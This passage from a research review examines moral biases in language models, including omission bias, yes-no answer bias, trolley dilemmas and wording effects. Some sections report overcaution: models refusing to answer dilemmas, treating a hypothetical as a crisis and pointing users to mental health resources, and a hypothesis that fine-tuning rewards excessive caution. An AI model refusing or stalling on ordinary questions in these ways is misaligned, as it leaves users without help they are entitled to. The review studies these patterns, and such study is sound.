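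If the two kinds of question count equally, the models chose the altruistic option about 75% of the time and inaction also about 75%. Cheung and colleagues found that models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. These figures suggest that such a difference can come entirely from cases where altruism requires no action.

Study 2, with 474 people, added reworded questions that left the choice unchanged. The omission bias appeared again. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Study 3, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers published their plans for both studies in advance.

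404 Media illustrates the second bias with someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The dilemma can be worded as whether to leave the call and help or as whether to stay on the call, and answering "no" to both versions gives no usable advice. In the Reddit dilemmas, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, or about two to seven times the human figure.

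404 Media also describes the Reddit questions as asking whether someone is in the wrong for doing something, and whether they would be in the wrong for not doing it. Taken literally, answering "no" to both is consistent, because both choices may be blameless. Two "no" answers are inconsistent only when the questions ask what to do, like the ones about the roommate.

Dolan reports that people showed neither bias in the Reddit dilemmas. Psychologists have often found omission bias in people, but its size varies with the kind of story, and choosing between a partner and friends for the evening is very different from deceiving the police. The comparison with people is therefore more informative about these dilemmas than about omission bias in general. A fourth study by Cheung and colleagues suggests that the models acquired both biases when developers trained them as chatbots.

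### How the OMIT scenarios were chosen

Lee and colleagues wanted more scenarios than the 13 vignettes they counted in the earlier work, and a wider range of moral conflicts. They began with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, an existing collection, and narrowed them down as follows:

1. They labelled which option in each dilemma amounted to inaction, and dropped 19 dilemmas in which neither clearly did.
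2. A language model, GPT-5, rewrote each remaining dilemma as a pair of frames. Four pairs were malformed, which left 657.
3. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, answered both frames five times, each time under instructions to reason strictly as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist or a contractualist.
4. The researchers dropped 256 scenarios in which all five gave the same pair of answers.
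5. From the other 401, they kept the 218 in which at least one of the five consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite outcome.

In the omission frame, the rewriting instructions allow the person about to carry out the act to be a friend or colleague of the agent but never the agent's superior, because a model might otherwise answer "no" out of deference to authority.

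The last two steps strongly affect the results. Across the first eight models that Lee and colleagues tested, the average omission bias rate was about 0.30 in the selected scenarios, 0.17 in a random sample of all 657, and 0.12 in a sample of the rejected ones. The researchers present this as evidence that the selection works, since they wanted scenarios that would reveal the bias. But the headline rates therefore describe unusually contested dilemmas, and a model's rate across ordinary moral questions could be much lower. To select the scenarios, the researchers used disagreement between one model's answers under five sets of instructions, which may not match disagreement between philosophers.

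Lee and colleagues did not test the scenarios on people, so their results cannot show whether models favour omissions more than humans do. Contested dilemmas might well make people favour omissions more often too.

### What OMIT found

The omission bias rate ranged from 0.063 to 0.550 across the first eight models and from 0.060 to 0.252 across five more. The last column of the table contains the results of applying the formula given earlier to the published rates.

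| Model | Inaction in both | Action in both | Consistent outcome | Share of answers favouring inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 | 71% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 | 60% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.252 | 0.023 | 0.725 | 61% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.220 | 0.018 | 0.762 | 60% |
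| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.817 | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 | 58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.734 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 | 53% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.853 | 49% |

Lee and colleagues call omission bias "pervasive" because every model sometimes chose inaction in both frames. The last column supports a weaker claim. Ten of the thirteen models leaned towards inaction, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 were nearly balanced, and Gemini-2.0-Flash leaned towards action.

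The larger model had the lower omission bias rate in each of the three families that the researchers could compare. The rate fell from 0.550 to 0.298 for Gemma, from 0.491 to 0.110 for Llama and from 0.274 to 0.165 for Qwen. In all three, a rise in consistent outcomes accounted for most of the difference, so the larger models did not simply exchange one bias for the other. Lee and colleagues decline to call this a general law, since models of different sizes may also differ in their data and later training. A weaker tendency to answer "no" could also produce the same pattern.

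GPT-4o had apparently different results in the two studies. It was one of the four models in which Cheung and colleagues studied omission bias, yet in OMIT it chose inaction twice in only 13 scenarios and action twice in 19. Part of the reason may be that OMIT always counts "no" as inaction, so a tendency to answer "no" raises a model's inaction count. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheung and colleagues, reports that GPT-4o was the exception to this tendency.

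This cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not account for the leaning towards inaction in the earlier study. The dilemmas and instructions also differ. A company may change a model without changing its name, so the two groups may not have tested the same GPT-4o. With so many differences, the comparison mainly shows that an omission bias found with one set of dilemmas may not appear with another.

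### Prompts that lower or raise the rate

Lee and colleagues also tested four ways of getting a model to reason before giving its final answer. The table gives averages for the first eight models, with the share of inaction again calculated from the published rates.

| Instruction | Inaction in both | Action in both | Consistent outcome | Share favouring inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 | 62% |
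| Think step by step | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 | 50% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 | 55% |
| Give an answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 | 68% |
| Give an answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 | 78% |

Step-by-step reasoning eliminated the models' average bias towards inaction. They still chose opposite outcomes in about 28% of pairs, but these inconsistencies leaned towards action as often as inaction. There were exceptions to the average, such as Llama-3.1-8B, whose omission bias rate rose from 0.491 to 0.896 when it had to state a principle first.

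Both methods that backfired require a tentative answer before any other reasoning. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model produces a premature "no" and then rationalises it, whereas a model that begins with a moral principle can apply the same principle in both frames. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B had to decide whether to report a colleague who was illegally giving medicine to poor patients. When it answered directly, it chose inaction in both frames. When it reasoned first, it mentioned the patients' needs in both frames, and decided not to file a report but to withdraw one already submitted.

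The researchers' own check gives this explanation only mixed support. They examined 517 cases in which a model had first chosen inaction twice and then reasoned step by step. The model became consistent in 270 cases, still chose inaction twice in 174, and switched to action twice in 73. Talk of principles or duties appeared in 61% of the cases that became consistent and 62% of those that switched to action twice, compared with 45% of those that still chose inaction twice. Such talk was therefore associated with changing the answers, but not particularly with making them consistent.

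This result is a little like the claim that reasoning corrects people's first moral reactions, which has not held up well in experiments on humans. The comparison is loose because a model answering directly has to produce "yes" or "no" almost at once, while a person under time pressure may still have reasoned silently. Any text the model writes beforehand also becomes part of the input it uses to predict the answer.

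### Newer models and the form of the answer

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The 20 dilemmas came from the materials Cheung and colleagues used, nearly all word for word. The study collected about 1.35 million answers across different settings for how much the models reasoned.

Huang asked whether a model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model supports the option with the better overall result when this takes a "yes", and *p*₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Huang then calculates two quantities:

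- The model's stance is *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1. It runs from −1 for constant rejection of the option to 1 for constant support.
- The pull of the answer is *p*₊ − *p*₋. It is 0 if the form of the question makes no difference.

A model that always answers "no" has *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1. Its stance is 0 and its pull is −1, so all its apparent opinions come from how the questions are worded.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, came close to this. When the question listed "yes" before "no", the pull was −0.91. Huang reversed the order and found that −0.70 of this came from the word "no" itself and −0.21 from a tendency to choose whichever answer came last. When "no" is listed first, the two tendencies oppose each other, so the pull is −0.49. These figures rest on fewer usable answers than planned, but a pull this large is hard to explain by chance.

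The finding matters for OMIT, in which the same model chose inaction both times in 39 scenarios and action both times in only one. OMIT's instructions also mention "yes" before "no", so both tendencies would favour "no", which always means inaction. If these tendencies had been as strong there as in Huang's study, the model would probably have answered "no" both times in far more scenarios. But even much weaker tendencies could account for all 39 cases, so OMIT cannot show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours omissions as such.

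Other models had different problems. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no pull towards "yes" or "no". But when Huang replaced the two words with letters, the model showed a pull of 0.42 towards whichever letter stood for an affirmative answer, whether the question asked if it approved or opposed. This pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, which is compatible with no effect, when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing only the verb, as Cheung and colleagues had done. Claude Sonnet 5 had a pull towards "yes". A tendency to answer "no" is therefore not general among recent models, and researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

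Reasoning also helped some models here. Turning it on moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's pull about 0.70 closer to zero. But models don't always reason when asked to. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when set to low effort, produced no reasoning in 96.5% of its answers.

Small changes in presentation affect other moral tests too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and they reject earlier conclusions based on such tests. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers compared models with people directly by giving ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the questions and answer options that people had seen. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but a format that hardly affects people may still affect models strongly, so the researchers also checked for such effects.

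Huang solves this by letting the model state its decision in its own words and having a second model classify it. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and both found a clear decision in 97.5% of answers. These decisions also correlated with the models' numerical ratings of the options, typically at 0.87. A benchmark of paired frames could use the same method to avoid "yes" and "no" answers.

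Huang does not report a separate measure of omission bias, but the ranking of the dilemmas allows a rough check. Five of the 18 dilemmas in the main comparison are omission versions of others in the set. If models favoured omissions, they should support the option with the better overall result more when it requires only an omission. In the ranking by average stance, the omission version comes before its partner in two pairs and after it in the other three. This gives no sign of a consistent leaning, though five pairs could easily be too few to reveal a small one, and opposite leanings in different models could cancel out in the average.

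### Whether inaction in both frames is a mistake

Someone who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it may choose inaction in both frames without being inconsistent. Suppose a driver counts harm she does twice as much as harm she allows, and rates the deer's continued suffering at 10 and its death at 8. In the action frame, having the deer killed counts as 16 and leaving it to suffer counts as 10, so she does nothing. In the omission frame, stopping her friend from killing it counts as 20, because she would be responsible for the suffering, and letting the friend go ahead counts as 8, so she again does nothing. The deer is left to suffer in the first frame and killed in the second, even though she applies the same principle in both.

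If doing harm counts *k* times as much as allowing it, someone with this view chooses inaction in both frames whenever neither outcome is more than *k* times as bad as the other. If *k* = 2 and the death is rated at only 4, the driver would have the deer killed in the action frame, because 8 is less than 10, and would let the friend kill it in the omission frame.

The way OMIT selects scenarios makes this objection more serious. Scenarios that divide five moral outlooks probably tend to be ones with closely balanced outcomes, and those are exactly the cases where the driver's principle recommends inaction twice. Like the models, a perfectly consistent believer in the doctrine of doing and allowing would probably get a higher omission bias rate on the selected scenarios than on the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally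 better, but they still treat a lower rate as an improvement when the answers become consistent across the frames. It is an improvement only if the difference between doing and allowing does not matter, or matters less than the model's answers suggest.

However, the doctrine does not justify every case of double inaction, because OMIT varies acts and omissions, which do not always match doing and allowing. In one of its examples, someone has promised to repay a rich relative but is short of money. In the action frame, the question is whether to start the repayment. In the omission frame, it is whether to cancel a bank transfer that will go through the next morning. The debtor keeps his own money and breaks the same promise whether he never sets up the transfer or cancels it. Few defenders of the doctrine would say that he does harm in one case and merely allows it in the other. If a model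 answers "no" to both questions, it seems to favour not acting, whatever the action would be.

There can be other good reasons to leave a plan alone. Lee and colleagues introduce the problem with a model that advises letting a scheduled operation go ahead but advises against arranging the same operation if nobody has scheduled it. They stipulate that the patient's condition and the risks are identical. In real life, though, a doctor's decision to schedule an operation is evidence that the patient needs it. The advice of a model trained on text about real hospitals might reasonably reflect this, just as the answers of participants in trolley experiments reflect their doubts about whether a man's body would stop a trolley.

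*CogBias* (2026) distinguishes status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs, from omission bias, and cites experiments by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron that separated the two in people. In OMIT, doing nothing always leaves the expected course of events in place, so the benchmark cannot separate the two biases. Researchers could separate them by adding a third frame in which the friend has planned to kill the deer but needs an explicit instruction to go ahead or to stop. Neither answer would be an omission, so omission bias could not explain any remaining preference for going ahead.

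A yes-no bias has no comparable defence. Huang acknowledges that answering "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" might express neutrality, but the person on the call must either stay or leave, and no moral theory makes the right choice depend on which option the question mentions. In the argument from morally irrelevant factors, the premise that wording is irrelevant is as secure as such a premise can be, whereas philosophers dispute the premise that the difference between acts and omissions is irrelevant. Evidence of a yes-no bias therefore weakens the support that a model's single answer gives to any moral conclusion, although it cannot show whether the person should stay on the call or go and help.

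## Trolley cases and irrelevant details in language models

Throwing the switch and pushing the man are both acts, so a bias towards inaction cannot explain why anyone approves of the first and condemns the second. A language model that judges the two cases differently must be responding to something else. That might be the push, the use of the man as a means, or the many published discussions in which writers approve of the switch and condemn the push.

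### The switch and the footbridge

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl compared two OpenAI models on these cases. GPT-4o answers directly, while o1-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. GPT-4o approved of throwing the switch in 41.5% of its answers and never approved of the push. o1-mini approved of the switch in 99.2% of its answers and of the push in 40.1%. The researchers asked whether models that are better at logic are also more susceptible to utilitarian arithmetic, much as Greene thinks reasoning leads people to consequentialist answers.

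Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment. He tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which both answer directly, and replaced o1-mini, which OpenAI had retired, with two other reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. These versions date from July 2024 to April 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

The original prompt stated that the model knew the trolley problem, included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no and the number of people who would die. Himmelreich found that, in 1,000 answers per model, GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever 30.3% of the time, o3 87.2% and o3-mini 100%. But GPT-4o-mini, which Pfeffer and his co-authors had not tested, approved 99.2% of the time, even though it does not reason before answering.

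He then changed the wording in three ways. One version listed "No" before "Yes". Another described the case instead of naming it. The third asked whether the act was morally permissible rather than whether the user should do it. Each model answered each version 100 times. The tables show how many answers approved, disapproved or did neither.

| Switch case | Original wording | "No" listed first | Case described | "Morally permissible?" |
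|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 17 / 69 | 14 / 14 / 72 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 88 / 12 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 / 0 / 14 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 97 / 1 / 2 |

| Footbridge case | Original wording | "No" listed first | Case described | "Morally permissible?" |
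|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

Every model rated the switch permissible more often than the push under every wording, so the human asymmetry appears in all 16 comparisons, but its size varies widely. When the cases were described, GPT-4o rated the switch permissible every time and the push never, a sharper division than Hauser and colleagues found in people. At the other extreme, GPT-4o-mini rated the switch permissible 100 times and the push 92 times.

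The switch case is weak evidence that reasoning makes models more consequentialist. GPT-4o's approval rose from 14% to 99 or 100% when Himmelreich described the case or asked about permissibility, and all four models were then close to full approval. He concludes that reasoning made the answers more stable, not more utilitarian.

The footbridge case supports the idea better. When he described it, o3-mini approved of the push 71% of the time and o3 43%, while the two models without reasoning never did. The original wording hid most of this difference because the reasoning models usually refused to answer. But the pattern does not extend to the permissibility question, where o3 approved 9% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 92%.

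"Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are different questions, though Himmelreich treats the wordings as different ways of measuring the same disposition. Someone who thinks the bystander may throw the switch but does not have to could answer no to the first and yes to the second. This difference cannot explain GPT-4o's jump to 100%, since the version that described the case still asked "Should I?". It might partly explain why GPT-4o-mini changed its answer about the push.

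GPT-4o-mini's answers may also reflect a tendency to say "yes". When Himmelreich asked whether the user should *not* pull the lever, the model answered "Yes, don't pull the lever" 91 times out of 100, though it had approved of pulling it every time under the original wording. On Huang's measures from the previous section, this is a stance of only 0.09 in favour of pulling the lever and a pull of 0.91 towards "yes". The model's near-perfect approval of the switch is therefore weak evidence of what it favours. A tendency to say "yes" cannot explain all its answers, however, because it nearly always said "no" when asked whether to push the man.

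### Refusals

GPT-4o approved of the switch in 14 of 100 responses and answered "no" in 17. In another 48 it discussed the dilemma without choosing, and in 21 it refused to answer. Reading the 14% approval rate as 86% disapproval would therefore count 69 responses that gave no verdict as deontological judgments.

Researchers can't safely count o3-mini's refusals as either "yes" or "no", because the answers that replaced them varied with the wording. The model refused the original footbridge question 86 times. Listing "No" first reduced the refusals to 52, and most of the new answers were "no". Describing the case eliminated the refusals, and most answers were "yes".

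In 28 of the footbridge refusals that Pfeffer and his co-authors collected, o1-mini treated the story as a real crisis rather than a moral dilemma and directed the user to mental health resources.

Himmelreich considers the objection that a refusal may be morally significant because it could reflect the moral views its developers trained into the model. He replies that GPT-4o often discussed the dilemma at length after refusing to answer, and that its refusal rate depended on the form and date of the question. Besides, a rule against telling users to kill someone only governs advice, so a person could follow it and still think the bystander may throw the switch.

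Refusals don't fully explain GPT-4o's low approval. Of the 31 clear answers it gave to the original question, 17 were "no". When Himmelreich asked "Should you pull the lever?", nearly all the refusals disappeared, but the model still gave 59 "no" answers and 38 "yes" answers. It seems to have approved reliably only when the question described the case or asked about permissibility.

The date matters because GPT-4o's answers changed while Himmelreich was collecting them. On 5 March 2026, it approved of the switch 30.3% of the time. Nine days later, the same version of the model, with the same question and settings, approved 14% of the time, and answers that took neither side rose from 49% to 69%. On the first day, approval had stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the session. He suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model, but he did not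 record the identifier that might have confirmed this. Such changes could also contribute to disagreements between studies, including the one over GPT-4o's omission bias.

### The same questions put to people

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* compares answers from ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet with those of Iranian students and other Iranian adults, who read the dilemmas in Persian or in a second language. In one version of the trolley problem, respondents could push a stranger to save five workers, throw a switch that would kill one worker and save three, or do nothing. About 27% of people chose the push, 34% the switch and 39% neither. Both models chose the switch. When the only choice was whether to push, both models chose not to, while 35% to 50% of people chose to push, depending on the language.

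The models gave the more common human answer to the footbridge question, but the researchers recorded only one answer from each model, which doesn't show how strongly it favoured that answer. A single "no" could come from a model that would say "yes" 40% of the time. The researchers also used the ordinary chat websites and asked again when a model refused. Newer versions made the same choices as older ones 82% of the time for ChatGPT and 71% for Sonnet.

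Other dilemmas in the study offered a direct way of harming someone, an indirect way, and doing nothing, each rated from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). In one, a hospital director could save five patients by taking a young man off a ventilator or by sharing his oxygen with them, which would also kill him. ChatGPT rated taking him off the ventilator 2 and sharing his oxygen 4, while Sonnet rated them 4 and 5. People also preferred sharing. But Sonnet rated the direct harm higher in a story about a driver who could save a mother and her children by swerving into an elderly woman, which it rated 6, or by hitting the car in front, which it rated 3.

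ChatGPT's answers were also hard to reconcile. It rated the removal of the young man only 2 out of 7, but in a yes-or-no question it approved of a director taking his own son off a ventilator to save five patients. The first question offered an alternative and a scale, and the second did not, so the difference in its answers may come from the form of the questions rather than a view about ventilators.

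Both models usually gave inaction a very low rating. In the ventilator and driving stories, ChatGPT rated it 1 and Sonnet rated it 2. This seems to differ from the leaning towards inaction that Cheung and colleagues found. However, the stories described many preventable deaths, and a model may avoid recommending an act without rating inaction as moral.

### Means, side effects and avoidable harm

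The switch and footbridge cases differ in both personal force and the use of a victim as a means, so comparing a model's answers to them cannot show which difference the model responds to. The cases are also so famous that a model may have learned the usual verdicts without learning any general pattern.

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, avoided both problems with new stories that varied one feature at a time. GPT-4 filled in templates based on diagrams of what causes what. In one story, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which means that residents temporarily lose a place they love. The researchers varied three features:

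- The harm was either a means to the good result or a side effect.
- The harm was either evitable, so that it depended on Noor, or inevitable, because the city had ordered construction there anyway.
- Noor either renovated the park herself or did not stop a colleague from doing so.

One hundred people read stories from ten scenarios and rated how permissible the behaviour was. They rated harm as a means 0.09 points less permissible than harm as a side effect (95% interval 0.03 to 0.16), and avoidable harm 0.24 points less permissible than unavoidable harm (0.18 to 0.31). GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed the same two patterns.

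Fränken and colleagues report that the contrast between acts and omissions had no clear effect in people or in either model, though the human interval excluded zero. People rated acts 0.08 points more permissible (0.02 to 0.15), the reverse of the expected omission bias. In these stories, somebody else does the harm when Noor does nothing, unlike in the case of the stranger left to drown. The harms were also mild, because earlier work had suggested that severe harm would hide the other effects.

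Both models date from 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on stories that it had written. Still, the stories were new, so neither model could have answered by recalling what philosophers say about trolley cases.

The table compares these results with the human asymmetries. The only robust match is higher approval of the switch than of the push, and only the direction of that difference is robust.

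| Human pattern | How far the models reproduce it |
|---|---|
| More approval for the switch than for the push | In every comparison by Himmelreich, with a gap of between 8 and 100 percentage points |
| Most answers condemn the push | Under every wording for GPT-4o, under some wordings for GPT-4o-mini and o3, and under none for o3-mini |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | In two models from 2023, with a small effect in people and no test of different wordings |
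| Harm that depends on the agent is worse than harm that would happen anyway | In the same two models |
| Harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions | Not clearly in Fränken and colleagues' stories, and in other tests it depends on the model, the dilemmas and the wording |
| Personal force makes harm as a means worse | Unknown, because none of these studies varied force alone |

Researchers could test the last pattern simply by asking language models about the push and the trap door in otherwise identical words, as Greene's group did with people.

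### Reasons before and after an answer

A model's explanation of its choice might also show whether it applies a principle. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 short dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. A car's brakes fail, and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups differ in size, age, gender, fitness or social status. The model had to either reason before deciding or explain its decision afterwards.

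Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, eight of them consequentialist and eight deontological. Samway and colleagues then subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share. The average difference was 0.052 for reasons given before the decision and 0.230 for those given afterwards, so about 53% of the earlier reasons and 62% of the later ones were consequentialist. The two kinds were therefore almost equally common before the decision, although Samway and colleagues describe the earlier reasons as mostly deontological.

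Models that reasoned first also saved more people. On a scale where 0 means always saving the smaller group and 1 means always saving the larger one, they scored 0.792, compared with 0.641 for models that decided first. Separately, the researchers matched six reasoning models with similar ordinary models, and the reasoning model scored higher in all six pairs. Similarly, o3 and o3-mini were more willing to approve of the push when the question described the case.

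The way the reasons were categorized partly explains why models used more deontological reasons and yet saved more lives. Treating everyone's life as equally valuable counted as deontological, though a strict utilitarian would also accept it. Models that gave this reason more often also tended to save the larger group more often. None of the 16 categories concerns using someone as a means or the difference between killing and letting die, so the results don't show whether models appeal to the principles that matter in the footbridge case.

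Explanations that a model gives after its decision are poor evidence of how it reached that decision, because words written later cannot have influenced it. Samway and colleagues also found that reasons given before the decision were more closely associated with it. Their figures leave out refusals, because they asked a model up to ten times until it gave a reason and a decision in the right format.

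### Labels and order

Nobody thinks it matters morally whether an option is called "Case 1" or "(A)". To test the effect of such labels, Oh and Demberg repeated a 2024 study in which Kazuhiro Takemoto gave Moral Machine dilemmas to language models.

They found a flaw in how the earlier study arranged the options. When the groups differed in size, Case 1 was the option that counted as favouring the larger group about 75% of the time, so a program that always printed "Case 1" would have appeared to favour saving more lives. Each label also always went with the same action, either swerving or driving straight on, so a preference for one label would have looked like a preference for acting or for not acting. One small model, Llama-2-7B, did favour "Case 1". When the labels were letters instead, it nearly always chose "(B)", and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

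Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and gave four models 16 versions of each dilemma. The versions differed in details such as labels, order and punctuation, and a few changed the instructions slightly. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the four, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.61% of dilemmas. The other three did so in 1.28%, 0.01% and 0%. Random choices would all match in about 0.003% of dilemmas, so the largest model's choices were far from random, though its answer still varied across versions in most dilemmas.

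Llama-3.1-70B's preferences also differed in strength. The researchers asked it three versions of each dilemma in which the groups differed in only one respect, to see whether it made the same choice every time. Random answers would be inconsistent 75% of the time. The model's answers were inconsistent an average of 22% of the time when the groups differed in size and 16% when the choice was between people and pets, but 70% when the groups differed in gender.

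Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason reliably about moral dilemmas. This is a fair conclusion about Llama-2-7B, but a model may also change its answers because it has no preference. If a man's life and a woman's life matter equally, and the model must still choose one, something irrelevant has to settle the choice. The instability is more worrying when the answer should be clear. In a control experiment where one option killed people and the other killed nobody, Llama-3.1-70B chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, but it was correct under every version of the question in only about 65% of the dilemmas.

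### Unrelated emotional text

Besides the labels in a question, a user may mention something irrelevant to it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) puts short passages before moral questions. An unpleasant one describes a drunk, foul-smelling man who grabs the reader's sleeve at a railway station. A neutral one is about brushing out a complicated hairstyle, and a pleasant one is about a quiet Saturday breakfast. The dilemma follows, starting with the word "Later".

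Across nearly 700 dilemmas with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, one study measured how likely language models were, on average, to choose the option that followed a moral rule.

| Model | No passage | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
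| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues emphasise that such passages can shift judgements by more than 30%. That figure comes from Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. Its average probability of following the rule fell by about 20 points after neutral passages and by only 9 more after unpleasant ones, so emotion accounts for less than a third of the drop. The much larger GPT-4.1 moved by about one point.

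In two of the models, unpleasant text had more effect on clear cases than on ambiguous ones. Qwen3-4B fell by 12 points in the clear dilemmas but by only 2 or 3 in 680 ambiguous ones. People seem to be affected more in ambiguous cases, which is one of Kumar and May's reasons for thinking that framing effects do not affect most moral beliefs. That defence would not work for a small model whose answers change most in the clear cases.

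The passages also affected judgements about other people. Qwen3-4B's average probability of calling an everyday action wrong rose from 12% with no passage to 17% after a neutral one and 33% after an unpleasant one. GPT-4.1's probability rose more after neutral passages than after unpleasant ones, so unpleasantness alone does not explain the effect. Pictures had much weaker effects than text. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect, while letting them reason first reduced it but did not remove it.

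In one example, Qwen3-4B predicted what the user would do based on whether an earlier bad experience might have put them in a negative mood. The question was "Which of the following would you do?", and someone's mood helps predict what they will do even though it does not affect what they ought to do. Some of the shift in these dilemmas may therefore come from the ambiguity of the question. This is less likely to explain the harsher verdicts on other people's actions, where the question was whether the action was wrong.

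### Context that may be relevant

A judgement should change when something morally important changes, so sensitivity to context is not always a fault. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, rewrote ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, which Shaw's group also used. In one dilemma, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. The consequentialist version spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, the emotional version vividly describes the victims' suffering, and the relational version replaces strangers with people close to the agent, such as family.

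Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points for each kind of change. Sauter and Schirmer averaged their results over three forms of the question and both orders of the options, so a preference for one label is unlikely to explain the shifts. In Shaw and colleagues' ambiguous dilemmas, irrelevant passages moved the average by no more than about 5 points in any model. The two studies tested mostly different models, but their results suggest that possibly relevant details often shift models' answers more than plainly irrelevant ones do, at least in hard cases.

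Philosophers disagree about whether the added details are morally relevant. Singer would deny that a hostage's life matters more because the hostage is a relative, while many deontologists think people have special duties to their families. Vivid descriptions of screaming add no deaths or injuries, though they may remind a reader how bad the suffering is. Even the consequentialist version is supposed to leave the outcomes unchanged, so someone who had already taken the benefit into account would have no reason to change their answer.

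Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Their approval of breaking the rule rose by 12.2 points in the relational versions, 10.5 in the emotional versions and 8.3 in the consequentialist versions. On average, the models showed the opposite order, shifting most in the consequentialist versions and least in the relational ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, as emotional and relational details affected it most. The human sample was small and the three figures are fairly close, so their order is less certain than the finding that all three kinds of detail affected people.

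A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers when people changed theirs. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched the human verdict in only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts in the emotional versions correlated with people's at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the verdict in 50%, but its shifts in the emotional versions correlated with people's at only 0.20.

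## Whether the models' asymmetry comes from human text or from later training

A language model could acquire a moral asymmetry from human text or during later training, and there are three main explanations of where it comes from.

The text hypothesis is that models learn the asymmetry from human writing, in which people may condemn harmful acts more often and more harshly than harmful omissions. The caution hypothesis is that fine-tuning produces it by accident, because raters mark a model down more for harmful advice than for excessive caution. The norms hypothesis is that it comes from developers training models to follow written principles under which causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

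| Hypothesis | Asymmetry in the base model | Effect of changing the later training | Pattern in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Already present | Small | Similar to people's |
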